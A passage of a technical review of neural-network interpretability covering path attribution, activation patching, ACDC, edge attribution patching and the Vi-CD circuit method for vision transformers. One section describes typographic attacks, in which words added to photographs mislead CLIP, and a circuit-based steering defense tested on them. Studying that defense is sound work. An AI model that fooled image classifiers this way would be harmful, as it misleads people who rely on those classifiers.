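score(x → u → v → y) = ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂v × ∂v/∂u × ∂u/∂x × dx/dα dα

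The scores of all paths from one pixel sum to that pixel's integrated gradient, and the scores of all paths through one unit sum to that unit's conductance. The scores of all paths together sum to the change in the output.

Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) proposed an equivalent definition in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*. Liu and colleagues extended the definition to any subnetwork in their Complete Path Contribution framework. A subnetwork's score is the sum of its paths' scores, so the scores of edges, channels and whole layers are on the same scale.

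The toy network from the first section, d = a + b − c with c = ab, shows how the calculation works. As before, a = 1 and b = 2, and both baselines are zero. Along the line, a equals α and b equals 2α.

| Path | Product of gradients × rate of change of the input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| a → d | 1 × 1 | +1 |
| a → c → d | (−1) × 2α × 1 | −1 |
| b → d | 1 × 2 | +2 |
| b → c → d | (−1) × α × 2 | −1 |

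The four scores add up to the output, 1. The two paths from a cancel each other, as before, and c has a conductance of −2. If we used only the gradients at the final input, each path through c would score −2, and the total would be −1 instead of 1.

A path-scoring method has to multiply the gradients of a path's edges at each point on the line before averaging over the line. For example, the unit h from the earlier example could feed an output y = ReLU(h + x − 2), which also receives x directly. As x goes from 0 to 2, the gradient of x → h is 1 in the first half of the line and 0 in the second, while the gradient of h → y is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. Each gradient averages ½, so multiplying the averages by the change in x would give the path a score of 2 × ½ × ½ = ½. The correct score is zero because one of the two gradients is 0 in each half, and the direct path from x to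 y gets the whole output of 1.

### Finding the strongest paths

With billions of paths, scoring them all is infeasible, so a method has to find the high-scoring ones without scoring the rest. The integral makes this hard because each score is a sum of products, one for each step along the line, and the best way to continue a path therefore depends on how it began. Without the integral, each score would be a single product whose logarithm is a sum over edges, and standard longest-path algorithms would apply.

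*Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) therefore used a greedy search on BERT, a text-only transformer. At each layer, the search adds the node that keeps the most influence on the paths through all the nodes chosen so far. The resulting path scored higher than almost all of 1,000 randomly chosen alternatives. But the more detailed of the paper's two graphs has at least 10¹¹ paths, so stronger ones could easily exist.

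Liu and colleagues use a best-first search, which does guarantee the strongest paths. It builds paths from the input towards the output and keeps a queue of unfinished ones, ordered by an upper limit on how large the score of any completion could be. It works as follows:

1. Before the search, go backwards from the output. For every neuron and every integration step, record the largest absolute product of gradients on any route from that neuron to the output.
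2. For an unfinished path, multiply its own product at each step by the recorded maximum for its last neuron, and add up the absolute values. No completion can exceed this bound.
3. Take the item with the largest bound from the queue, extend it to every neuron in the next layer, and put the extensions back. A finished path goes back with its exact score.
4. When a finished path reaches the front of the queue, report it. Every other path must be weaker or equal, because its bound is no higher.

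Suppose an unfinished path has products of 0.5 and 0.1 at two integration steps, where the recorded maxima are 2 and 4. The bound on its score is 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4, so the search can report a finished path that scores 1.5 without extending the unfinished one. Using the larger maximum, 4, for both steps would raise the bound to 2.4, and the search would have to extend the unfinished path before reporting the finished one.

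The largest network tested was a digit classifier with 12 hidden layers of 128 neurons, which has about 1.5 × 10²⁸ paths. The search found the strongest 100,000 in 11 minutes on a laptop. It could be slower on other networks if the bounds are looser.

The guarantee matters in practice. In a network with three hidden layers, Liu and colleagues also tried building paths from the highest-scoring edges in each layer. To include all the strongest paths this way, they had to list about 100 times as many paths as they wanted. When they started from the highest-scoring neurons instead, they had to list about 10,000 times as many.

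Liu and colleagues describe computation as sparser at the level of paths because fewer than 0.1% of the paths account for half of the output, compared with about 1% of the edges or nearly 10% of the neurons in a layer. But in a network with 1.6 billion paths, 0.1% is 1.6 million paths, while 10% of a layer is only 13 neurons. A short list of the strongest paths may therefore explain little of the output.

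### Excitation and inhibition

Liu and colleagues use path scores to measure how much of a network's activity cancels out. They divide the gross contribution, which ignores signs, by the size of the net contribution. If a neuron's paths contribute +5 and −4, the gross is 9, the net is 1 and the ratio is 9.

They applied this to the first hidden layer of the three-layer digit classifier, for every combination of ten digits and ten logits. The ratio was roughly three times as large when they split each neuron's contribution into paths as when they split it only into edges. Networks trained from three random seeds gave nearly the same result. Some increase was likely from arithmetic alone, because dividing an edge's score into parts can raise the gross total but never lower it, so the main finding is the size of the increase.

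The second network models the mouse retina. Its three layers predict how 36 retinal ganglion cells, which send the eye's output to the brain, fire in response to natural movies. Each of its two hidden layers has 16 channels, so 256 channel-level paths lead to each cell. The gross contribution was a median of 6.2 times the net, ranging from 2.7 to 12.8 across cells, and inhibition made up 45% of the gross contribution.

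In one cell, the strongest inhibitory paths ran through the same second-layer channels as the strongest excitatory ones and were active when excitation peaked. Liu and colleagues suggest that this inhibition sharpens the timing of the cell's response. These results describe the model directly and the retina only indirectly. The model's predictions had a median correlation of 0.42 with the recorded firing rates, or 0.60 after correcting for noise in the recordings.

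They analysed a full-size image classifier, ViT-B/16 (ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches), more coarsely. They chose two layers and sorted paths by whether each path went through an attention head or bypassed the heads through the residual stream at each layer. For photographs of pill bottles, when the chosen layers were 1 and 10, paths that bypassed the heads in both layers accounted for nearly all of the logit. When the layers were 1 and 5, or 5 and 10, paths through the heads of layer 5 accounted for a large share.

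Paths through a head in layer 1 and a head in layer 5 contributed little in total, because positive and negative contributions of similar size cancelled. The pattern also changed sign between photographs of the same class. Liu and colleagues do not claim to know what these pairs of heads compute.

### Comparison with path patching and Shapley values

The most direct way to test a path is to change the information on it and leave the other paths unchanged. This is difficult in an ordinary network because paths share units. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) solves this by rewriting the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. The toy network becomes d = a₁ + b₁ − a₂b₂, where a₂ and b₂ are the copies that go through c. Patching a path replaces its copy with the value from another input, here the zero baseline.

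The result depends on which other paths the researcher has already patched. With everything else intact, patching a → c → d raises the output by 2, so the path's effect is −2. If the baseline has already replaced b₂, the product is zero anyway and the effect is 0. A Shapley value, a concept from game theory, averages a path's effect over all such combinations:

| Path | Path score | Effect with other paths intact | Effect with other paths patched | Shapley value |
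|---|---|---|---|---|
| a → d | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| a → c → d | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| b → d | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| b → c → d | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |

The path score equals the Shapley value here and takes far less computation. With k paths, computing the exact Shapley value of one path means evaluating 2^(k−1) combinations of the others. That is 8 combinations in the toy network, but the calculation is infeasible for thousands of paths.

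The two measures can differ. In the earlier network with the ceiling unit, the path through h scores 0 and the direct path scores 1. But patching either path with the other intact lowers the output from 1 to 0, and the Shapley values are ½ each. A network may therefore need a path that scores 0. Sundararajan and colleagues found a similar disagreement for inputs, using the function min(x₁, x₂), and thought it somewhat subjective to prefer one answer over the other.

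On real images, path scores may differ only slightly from patching effects. For the 100 strongest paths from one neuron in the digit classifier, Liu and colleagues measured patching effects in 3,001 combinations. The path scores were close to those effects, and the gap was much smaller than many of the differences between combinations. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one neuron in a small network.

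### Influential neuron paths in vision transformers

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, looked for paths of single neurons in full-size models. Their paths contain one neuron from the MLP block of each layer. They score a set of N neurons by scaling all their activations together from zero to their actual values, w₁ to w_N, and recording how the probability p of the correct class responds:

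joint influence = (w₁ + … + w_N) × ∫₀¹ (∂p/∂w₁ + … + ∂p/∂w_N) dα

The search starts in the first layer and picks the neuron with the highest score. In the next layer, it tries every neuron together with the one already chosen, keeps the best pair, and repeats this through the last layer. ViT-B/16 has 3,072 neurons in each of 12 layers, so the search tries about 37,000 candidates for each image instead of 3,072¹² combinations. Like any greedy search, it can miss the best combination.

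To test the paths, Wang and colleagues set the chosen neurons to zero, or doubled them, and measured the change in accuracy on ImageNet. For comparison, they chose the most active neuron in each layer, or used a greedy search based on the path score of Lu and colleagues. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

| Model | Most active neurons zeroed | Path-score neurons zeroed | Joint-influence neurons zeroed | Joint-influence neurons doubled |
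|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +0.07 | −0.50 | −2.40 | +2.04 |
| ViT-B/32 | −0.15 | −1.24 | −3.81 | +3.06 |
| ViT-L/32 | +0.16 | −1.41 | −5.28 | +5.02 |
| MAE-B/16 | −2.80 | −15.67 | −26.50 | +7.28 |

A loss of 2.4 points is substantial for 12 neurons out of about 37,000. MAE-B/16, which first learned to fill in missing patches of images, depends on its chosen neurons far more than the other models do. The gains from doubling are less surprising, because the method uses the correct label to choose neurons that raise the probability of that label.

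It is less clear whether information travels along these sets of neurons. The formula holds every chosen neuron at an assigned value, so the score leaves out any effect that an earlier neuron has on the output through a later one in the set. The score is also not conserved, because it multiplies the total activation by the total gradient. With activations of 1 and 2 and constant gradients of 0.3 and −0.1, the output changes by 0.1, but the joint influence is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6.

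The ablation test is also weak evidence about which method traces routes better, though it is good evidence that joint influence finds important neurons. Zeroing a neuron removes its effect on every route, whereas the path score counts only the signal that passes through all 12 neurons in turn. That signal may be tiny in a network where most information can skip any given MLP block.

Wang and colleagues also found that similar classes tend to use similar neurons. In another experiment, they kept the 1 to 50 most frequently chosen neurons per layer for each class and zeroed some or all of the others. They chose the neurons using one set of images and tested the result on another. Accuracy held up well, and they conclude that most neurons are redundant. However, accuracy was highest with five neurons per layer and fell when they kept more, which is odd if the extra neurons are merely redundant.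 Keeping the neurons for one class may instead bias the model towards that class, which would raise accuracy if the test images also belong to it.

### Baselines, scale and attention

Every score based on integrated gradients depends on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image for object recognition because it contains no objects and produces class scores near zero. But integrated gradients multiplies by x_i − x′_i, the difference between the input and the baseline, which is zero for every black pixel. No path that starts in a zebra's black stripes can therefore receive credit.

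Liu and colleagues compared black, grey, white and average-image baselines for one neuron in the digit classifier. The amount of cancellation changed little, and the lists of strongest paths generally overlapped by more than 80%. On a few images, however, nearly every path changed sign between two baselines. This happened when the neuron's activation on the image was higher than on one baseline and lower than on the other. A path's sign can therefore be interpreted only relative to the baseline used.

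Path scores, like edge scores, depend on the choice of nodes. If c is not a separate node in the toy network, the only path from a to d has a score of zero, which hides the cancellation.

The exact search has so far worked only on small digit classifiers. Even the 12-layer network needed up to 80 GB of memory, more than twice what the laptop had. Liu and colleagues estimate that for GPT-2 small, a modest language model by current standards, storing the gradients between just one pair of layers would take 2.5 TB. Computing the gradients as needed would save memory but take longer.

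Each path may also matter less as the number of paths grows. Lu and colleagues studied an LSTM, an older type of language model, and found that one path from a singular subject to its verb carried 47% of the positive influence in sentences with 16 paths. In sentences with about 41,600 paths, the equivalent path still ranked first but carried only 7%.

Attention makes both problems worse. The first section's count of about 10¹⁷ paths through ViT-Base did not distinguish between source tokens. Distinguishing between the 197 tokens gives 2,365 options per layer and about 3 × 10⁴⁰ paths to the final class token, even without the MLP blocks.

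A head also multiplies each token's content by an attention weight, and both depend on the image. As with the product ab, the path method divides the result between the two. Liu and colleagues treat the whole head as one node, so its score combines the route that supplied the content with the routes that set the attention weights. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues kept these routes separate when they patched a two-layer text model. They tested a simple account of how the model continues repeated phrases, with one short route for the content and one for each of the two inputs that set the attention weights. These three routes together explained only 28% of the effect. Adding more routes through the first layer's heads raised this to 49%.

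## Activation patching and circuit discovery in vision transformers

An exact search for paths is not yet practical in full-size vision transformers, so researchers have looked for circuits made of edges instead. The most direct way to score an edge is to replace the information it carries and run the network again.

### Activation patching

Activation patching takes three forward passes:

1. Run the network on the clean input and record the output.
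2. Run it on the corrupted input and store every activation.
3. Run it on the clean input again, but replace one unit's activation with the stored one. Let all later units respond as usual.

The unit's effect is the difference in output between the first pass and the third. Every test can reuse the first two passes, so testing n units takes n + 2 forward passes and no backward passes. ViT-Base has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, so testing all of them takes 158 forward passes.

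The four-edge network from earlier shows how patching differs from attribution. Its output is y = 3·v1 + v2, with v1 = ReLU(u1 − u2) and v2 = ReLU(u1 + u2). On the clean input, u1 = 2, u2 = 1 and y = 6. Suppose the corrupted input gives u1 = 0 and leaves u2 at 1. Patching u1 lowers v1 from 1 to 0 and v2 from 3 to 1, so y falls from 6 to 1, an effect of 5. But the gradient of y with respect to u1 is 3 + 1 = 4, and multiplying it by the change of 2 in u1 gives an attribution of 8.

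The ReLU on v1 causes the whole gap, because it makes the edge u1 → v1 score 6 although its effect is only 3. The predicted loss of 2 through v2 is exact. The two methods give the same result for u2, because setting it to zero raises y by 2 and its attribution is −2.

Patching can also restore one clean activation in a corrupted run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes inserting a corrupted activation into a clean run as a test of whether a unit is necessary, and restoring a clean one as a test of whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give different results. If the corrupted input sets both u1 and u2 to zero, the output is 0, and restoring u1 alone raises it to 8. The effect is larger than 5 because u2 is still zero and does not inhibit v1.

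### Patching edges and paths

Patching a unit changes what it sends along all its outgoing edges. To patch a single edge u → v in a transformer, a researcher leaves u's output alone and replaces only u's term in the sum that v takes as input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* gives the general rule:

input to v = Σ_u [ i_uv × z_u + (1 − i_uv) × z′_u ]

Here i_uv is 1 if the edge is intact and 0 if it is patched, z_u is u's output in the current pass, and z′_u is its output in the corrupted run. The same rule applies to a whole circuit, with i_uv = 1 for the circuit's edges and 0 for all others. Leaving every edge intact gives the clean run, and patching every edge gives the corrupted run.

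Path patching isolates a longer connection. Wang and colleagues introduced it in their study of GPT-2 small to measure how one attention head, the sender, affects chosen later units, the receivers, without going through any other head. After the clean and corrupted runs, the method needs two more passes:

1. Run the clean input with the sender's activation from the corrupted run, and hold every other head at its clean activation. Let the MLP blocks respond, and store the activation that each receiver would have had.
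2. Run the clean input again, replace only the receivers' activations with the stored ones, and measure the output.

To trace a circuit, a researcher first treats the logits as the receiver and tests every head as a sender. The heads with large effects become the next receivers, and the search continues towards the input. Each round takes up to two passes per sender for each set of receivers, so the total number of passes grows quickly.

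*APP* (Andersen, Rudman et al., 2025) discarded unpromising heads before path patching in four language models. One of its two filters favours heads whose activations differ between clean and corrupted inputs. The filters removed 56% of the heads on average and cut the computation by 60–93%. Filtering alone produced larger circuits than path patching did, so it narrows the search but does not replace path patching.

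### Greedy edge pruning

Testing each edge separately can miss redundant routes, because patching one has no effect while the other still works. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, addressed this with a greedy method called ACDC, which leaves each rejected edge patched while it tests the next:

1. Start with the whole graph and choose a threshold τ.
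2. Go through the nodes from the output back to the input. At each node, patch one incoming edge in addition to all the edges already removed.
3. Measure how much further this moves the output from that of the intact network. If the increase is less than τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat for every edge. The edges that remain form the circuit.

With two redundant routes, ACDC removes the first and then has to keep the second. The resulting circuit is faithful but not complete.

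The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For the four-edge network, the plain difference from the intact output of 6 is enough. With corrupted activations of zero and τ = 1.5, a run that starts with the edges into v2 goes as follows:

| Edge tested | Output without it | Distance from 6 | Increase in distance | Decision |
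|---|---|---|---|---|
| u2 → v2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | remove |
| u1 → v2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | keep |
| u2 → v1 | 8 | 2 | 1 | remove |
| u1 → v1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | keep |

The circuit has two edges and an output of 8. If the run starts with the edges into v1 instead, removing u2 → v1 changes the output from 6 to 9, so the edge stays. The resulting circuit has three edges and an output of 5. In the first run, the inhibitory edge looked less important because the output had already fallen, and removing the inhibition partly offset the drop. Conmy and colleagues also found one case in which the order of the edges affected their results.

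ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges on a task where the model completes a range of years, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. But Conmy and colleagues report that the method is sensitive to the choice of metric and corrupted inputs, and tends to miss units that make the right answer less likely.

### Estimating the effect of patching

ACDC needs about one forward pass per edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced, estimates the effect of patching every edge at once. It assumes that the metric m changes in a straight line as the edge's activation moves from its clean value a_u to its corrupted value a′_u:

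m(edge patched) ≈ m(clean) + (a′_u − a_u) · ∂m/∂(input to v)

The estimated drop in the metric is the edge's score:

EAP score(u → v) = (a_u − a′_u) · ∂m/∂(input to v)

The activations and gradients are vectors, and the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products. If the corrupted activations are all zero, the score is activation times gradient. The four-edge network's scores of 6, −3, 2 and 1 are therefore also EAP scores.

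EAP-IG, from *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, applies the idea of integrated gradients. It replaces the gradient at the clean input with an average over n blends of the corrupted input x′ and the clean input x:

EAP-IG score(u → v) = (a_u − a′_u) · (1/n) Σ_k ∂m/∂(input to v), with gradients taken at x′ + (k/n)(x − x′) for k = 1, …, n

When the corrupted input changes only u1, five steps give u1 the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, and v1 is active in the last three. The score for the edge u1 → v1 is 2 × 3 × 3/5 = 3.6, which is much closer to the patching effect of 3 than EAP's score of 6 is. With more steps, the score approaches 3.

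The improvement depends on the corrupted input. If corruption sets both u1 and u2 to zero, v1 is active at every blend, and EAP-IG gives 6 again. EAP-IG averages over inputs in which all the evidence changes together, whereas patching changes one edge and leaves the others clean.

The methods differ greatly in cost. As *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out, exhaustive patching needs a forward pass for every edge, while EAP and its variants need a small, fixed number of passes:

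| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Patching every edge | 1 per edge, plus 2 | 0 |
| Path patching | 2 per sender for each set of receivers, plus 2 | 0 |
| ACDC | about 1 per edge, plus 2 | 0 |
| EAP | 2 | 1 |
| EAP-IG with five steps | 6 | 5 |

The count for EAP-IG applies to the version that blends inputs. Mueller and colleagues distinguish this version from one that blends activations separately at each layer, which takes more compute in deeper networks.

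In language models, EAP's estimates are rough but often useful. Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with patching effects in a small model that completes code documentation. The scores explained only 27% of the variance in the effects and were typically about twice as large. Even so, EAP recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges that remain.

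*Have Faith in Faithfulness* tested the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's scores correlated with patching effects at above 0.8 on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP selected many heads without selecting any edges into them.

Real patching scores did not always give the best circuit either. On a task about naming categories, a version of EAP-IG that used KL divergence did better than patching. Patching scores are exact for each edge, but they don't capture how edges interact. Patching did better on a task about which person receives an object, where its circuits soon passed a faithfulness of 0.8 while EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at 0.6.

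*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) handles interactions between edges by learning which edges to keep all at once. Each edge gets a number between 0 and 1 that blends its clean and corrupted activations. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to preserve the output while turning off as many edges as possible. On a harder version of the task about who receives an object, the method found circuits with 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method at the same faithfulness. It also scaled to a language model with 3.88 million edges, far too many for ACDC to test one by one.

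### Corrupting a photograph

All these methods need a corrupted input that lacks the relevant evidence but otherwise matches the clean one. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes making such pairs as the practical bottleneck even for text. They are harder still to make for photographs, because an object such as a zebra can cover dozens of patches anywhere in the image and has no obvious neutral replacement.

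A grey box over the zebra removes it but adds a shape that the network may respond to. A photograph of a horse looks natural, but its background is different too, so nearly every edge will carry a difference unrelated to stripes. Blur and noise damage the whole scene. *Readout is not Recovery* (2026) ran EAP on a vision-language model using photographs with 40% of the image covered, and only 27 of 100 candidate examples met its criteria for scoring.

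Vi-CD, which Żukowska and colleagues published in April 2026, uses a dataset of edited ImageNet photographs. Software has segmented the object in each photograph, cut it out and filled the hole with plausible background. For each class, Vi-CD takes 128 original photographs that the model classifies correctly, along with their edited versions.

Because the background is the same in both versions, an edge that carries only background information has the same activation in both runs. Patching that edge changes nothing, so Vi-CD removes it. Żukowska and colleagues intended this because they wanted circuits for objects, not for their usual surroundings. But it also means that a class circuit will not show when a classifier recognises zebras partly by the grass around them.

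The background evidence also remains when the circuit runs alone, because the removed edges carry activations from the edited photograph, which still contains the grass. The circuit's accuracy may therefore depend partly on evidence that reaches the output through edges outside the circuit. That evidence cannot be enough by itself, because circuits of randomly chosen edges do poorly in the same test.

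### The Vi-CD method

Vi-CD uses the graph of about 2,000 edges from the first section, in which all the heads in a layer share one attention-input node. This is a simplification, because each head computes a query, a key and a value from its input. The query and key determine the attention weights, and the value supplies the content to move. GPT-2 small, which has the same 12 layers of 12 heads as ViT-Base, has 32,491 edges if every head has separate query, key and value inputs.

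The shared node makes it practical to test every edge but makes the circuits less detailed. An edge can show that a head in layer 2 feeds the attention block in layer 5, but not which of that block's 12 heads uses the information, or whether that information affects the attention weights or the content. Each node also covers all image patches, so a circuit does not show where in the photograph the information came from.

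The search follows ACDC. It patches edges one after another with activations from the edited photographs and measures the change in the logit for the target class. If the change is below a threshold, the edge has little effect and can be removed. The paper's appendix states the opposite rule, that edges below the threshold stay in the circuit. This is presumably a mistake, since following it would discard the edges that matter most.

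Żukowska and colleagues set a separate threshold for each class, aiming to keep more than 80% of the original performance. The thresholds range from about 0.016 to 0.072 for a standard ViT-B classifier and from about 0.0005 to 0.001 for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

The finished circuit runs under the earlier rule for patched edges, with every edge outside the circuit carrying a stored output from the edited photograph. All heads in a layer take the same sum as input.

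### How sparse the circuits are

Żukowska and colleagues compared Vi-CD with EAP, EAP-IG and random pruning on the same graph. On ViT-B, Vi-CD's circuits reached near-perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges. At similar accuracy, these circuits were about ten times sparser than those from EAP-IG, the strongest of the other methods. EAP did little better than random pruning. The pattern was similar in OpenCLIP. Using 3, 5 or 10 steps made little difference to EAP-IG.

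This comparison measures accuracy only on photographs of the target class. A circuit that labeled every photograph "zebra" would get a perfect score, so the test does not show that a class circuit can reject other animals. In another experiment that partly fills this gap, Żukowska and colleagues merged the circuits for two classes and used the result, without further training, to tell photographs of the two classes apart. They also searched directly for circuits that distinguish two classes, and most of the edges in these had already appeared in circuits for both classes.

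The tenfold difference is also between methods that use very different amounts of computation. Vi-CD patches every edge at least once, which takes about 2,000 forward passes for a batch of photographs. EAP-IG with five steps needs six forward and five backward passes, so Vi-CD uses more than a hundred times as much computation. The extra computation should help somewhat, especially because a greedy search checks each removal on the partly pruned network, much as the final test does.

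Żukowska and colleagues adapted both gradient methods from language models, and a version designed for images might do better. But a similar gap exists in language models. On a task where models copy a word from earlier in a sequence, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that ACDC's circuits recovered 79–99% of the original accuracy in models with more than 160 million parameters, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size recovered only 2–15%. They point out that ranking edges independently can select a set that does not connect into a working circuit. This could also explain part of the gap in vision transformers. However, accuracy like ACDC's takes a lot of compute. Bayat Makou and colleagues' full extraction pipeline took about 736 GPU-hours to produce 75 circuits.

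These results are evidence against using EAP-IG to find very small circuits, but not against using it as a quick first filter. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that the version of EAP-IG that blends inputs had the best average score on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark for language models. Żukowska and colleagues' comparison omits EAP followed by a greedy search, which Syed and colleagues recommend, and the learned masks of Bhaskar and colleagues. Either might come close to Vi-CD's sparsity with less computation.

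The choice of replacement activations could matter too. Seth and colleagues warn that changing how removed units are replaced can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. Repeating the comparison with average activations would help show whether the tenfold gap depends on using edited photographs.

### Overlap between circuits

Żukowska and colleagues ran Vi-CD 20 times for each of ten classes, with a different sample of 128 photographs each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits by Jaccard similarity, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. Circuits for the same class typically had an overlap of 0.6 to 0.8. Two circuits of 200 edges with an overlap of 0.6 share 150 edges.

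How impressive this is depends on the size of the circuits. Two random circuits would have an overlap of about 0.05 if each contained 10% of the edges, and about 0.33 if each contained half. Żukowska and colleagues report that 34.5% of all edges appeared in at least 90% of the runs for a class. If that is a percentage of every edge in the graph, the circuits in this experiment were much larger than the 10% reported for ViT-B.

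Edges that start at attention heads varied most between runs, and using more photographs made the circuits more consistent. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to redundancy in the model, where several partly overlapping circuits can do the same job. Small differences in the samples could also change which edge the greedy search removes first, as in the four-edge example.

Visually similar classes had similar circuits. In OpenCLIP, the Pembroke corgi circuit shared far more edges with the Cardigan corgi circuit than with the revolver circuit. The revolver circuit was most similar to the assault rifle and rifle circuits. This makes it less likely that the search mostly selects edges that every class needs.

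### Using circuits to resist misleading text

Żukowska and colleagues also used Vi-CD to make CLIP less easily misled by text in photographs. To find the edges responsible, they reversed the usual roles of the two images. The photograph with added text was the clean input, because it produced the behaviour under study, and the original photograph was the corrupted one.

They then used the circuits to choose where to intervene. For each sending unit in a circuit, they averaged the difference between its normalised outputs with and without the text, which gave a vector v for each image patch. They removed part of the unit's output h in that direction:

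h_steered = h − α × ReLU(c) × v, where c = (h · v) / ‖v‖²

α sets the strength of the removal. With α = 1, the formula removes the whole component of h along v if that component is positive. The ReLU leaves negative components unchanged.

Żukowska and colleagues tested this with 13 words that were effective at misleading the model, using all the ImageNet labels as possible answers. An attack succeeds if the model gives the class named by the text as its top answer:

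| Added text | Attack success | Accuracy with the text | Accuracy without the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Words along the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The fall in attack success shown in the table is partly by design, because Żukowska and colleagues chose the strength that would reduce it by 90%. The drop in accuracy on ordinary photographs is more informative. It was less than 1.5 points for large and small text, but about 7 points for text along the border.

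A control experiment applied the same procedure to random edges. Accuracy fell about as much as it did with the circuit, but attack success fell by a smaller amount and less consistently. Strong steering of edges from outside the circuit, up to the middle layers, could even make the attacks more successful. The circuit therefore identifies better places to intervene than random selection does.

The experiment is stronger evidence for the choice of units than for the choice of edges, because the formula changes the sending unit's output, which appears to affect all of that unit's outgoing edges, including those outside the circuit. This distinction can matter greatly in language models, where Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing edges of a circuit's units, instead of only the selected ones, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

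A second test used RoCOCO, a benchmark for matching images with captions. It adds words about danger, such as the names of weapons, to some captions and measures how often a model matches the altered captions to harmless images. Steering with the circuits for three weapon classes lowered this rate from 11.7% to between 4.9% and 5.7%, while the average score for finding the right captions stayed the same or rose slightly. Random circuits of the same size also lowered the rate, to about 9%, so roughly 40% of the improvement does not depend on having found the right circuit.

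### Whether Vi-CD was the first

Żukowska and colleagues describe Vi-CD as the first method to apply circuit discovery on computation graphs to vision transformers, and say that earlier work on vision considered only circuits of neurons. The second claim is too broad. Cross-Layer Attribution (2024) scores the edges between channels, although it uses the scores to decide which channels to keep. Granular Concept Circuits, which Kwon and colleagues tested on two vision transformers and CLIP's image encoder in 2025, also builds its graphs by scoring edges. The residual replacement model, also from 2025, connects learned features across the layers of vision transformers.

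Vi-CD selects individual connections through the residual stream and runs the model with only those intact, whereas the first two select units, and their main tests remove whole units. This earlier work is consistent with the narrower claim that Vi-CD was the first to find circuits in vision transformers by patching these connections directly.

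## Graphs whose nodes are visual concepts

A circuit like Vi-CD's shows which attention heads and MLP blocks affected an answer, but not what information passed between them. An edge might carry evidence about stripes, grass or both. Another approach groups a layer's activations into visual concepts, such as wheels or asphalt, and scores the connections between concepts in different layers.

In these graphs, a concept is a cluster of similar activations, or a direction in a layer's activation space, that people can name by looking at example images. At one position, a layer with 512 channels produces 512 numbers, which define a point in a 512-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a particular mix of channels, so a concept doesn't have to match any single channel.

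### The Visual Concept Connectome

Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, build a graph of this kind for one class at a time. They start with 50 photographs of the class and a choice of layers:

1. Divide each photograph into regions. At the highest chosen layer, cluster the positions in the image by their activations. At the next layer down, cluster again inside each region, and continue to the lowest layer.
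2. Find the concepts in each layer. Run the network on each region alone, with the rest of the image blank, and average the layer's activations over all positions. Sort these averages into 25 clusters and drop the clusters that contain too few images. The centre of each remaining cluster is a concept.
3. Score the edges between concepts in different layers.

The regions come from each layer's own activations, so they suit the scale at which the layer works. In ResNet50, the average region covered 4% of the image in the first of four layers and 48% in the last. An older method that divides images by colour gave regions of about 2% at every layer. Part of the increase in ResNet50 is guaranteed, however, because every lower-layer region is a piece of a higher-layer one.

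The edge scores use concept activation vectors (CAVs), which are directions in a layer's activation space that point towards a concept. To find one, a researcher collects the layer's activations for examples of the concept and for random images, then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing to the concept's side.

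An older method, TCAV, uses this vector to test whether a concept affects a class logit. Kowal and colleagues' version, interlayer testing with concept activation vectors (ITCAV), tests whether it affects a later concept. Let v be the CAV of the earlier concept and q the centre of the later one. For an image region x that belongs to the later concept, let z be the earlier layer's activations and f(z) the later layer's:

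S(x) = −∇‖f(z) − q‖ · v

edge weight = number of regions with S(x) > 0 / number of regions

The gradient is with respect to z, so S(x) is positive if a small step towards the earlier concept brings the later activations closer to q. (The published formula omits the minus sign, but the paper's explanation requires it.) If a step towards "wheel" has this effect for 45 of 50 regions showing "wheel on the road", the edge has weight 0.9. Kowal and colleagues repeat the calculation with 20 sets of random images and keep an edge only if its weight differs significantly from 0.5. A four-layer graph took about 15 minutes on one GPU, and a graph of every layer took 36 hours.

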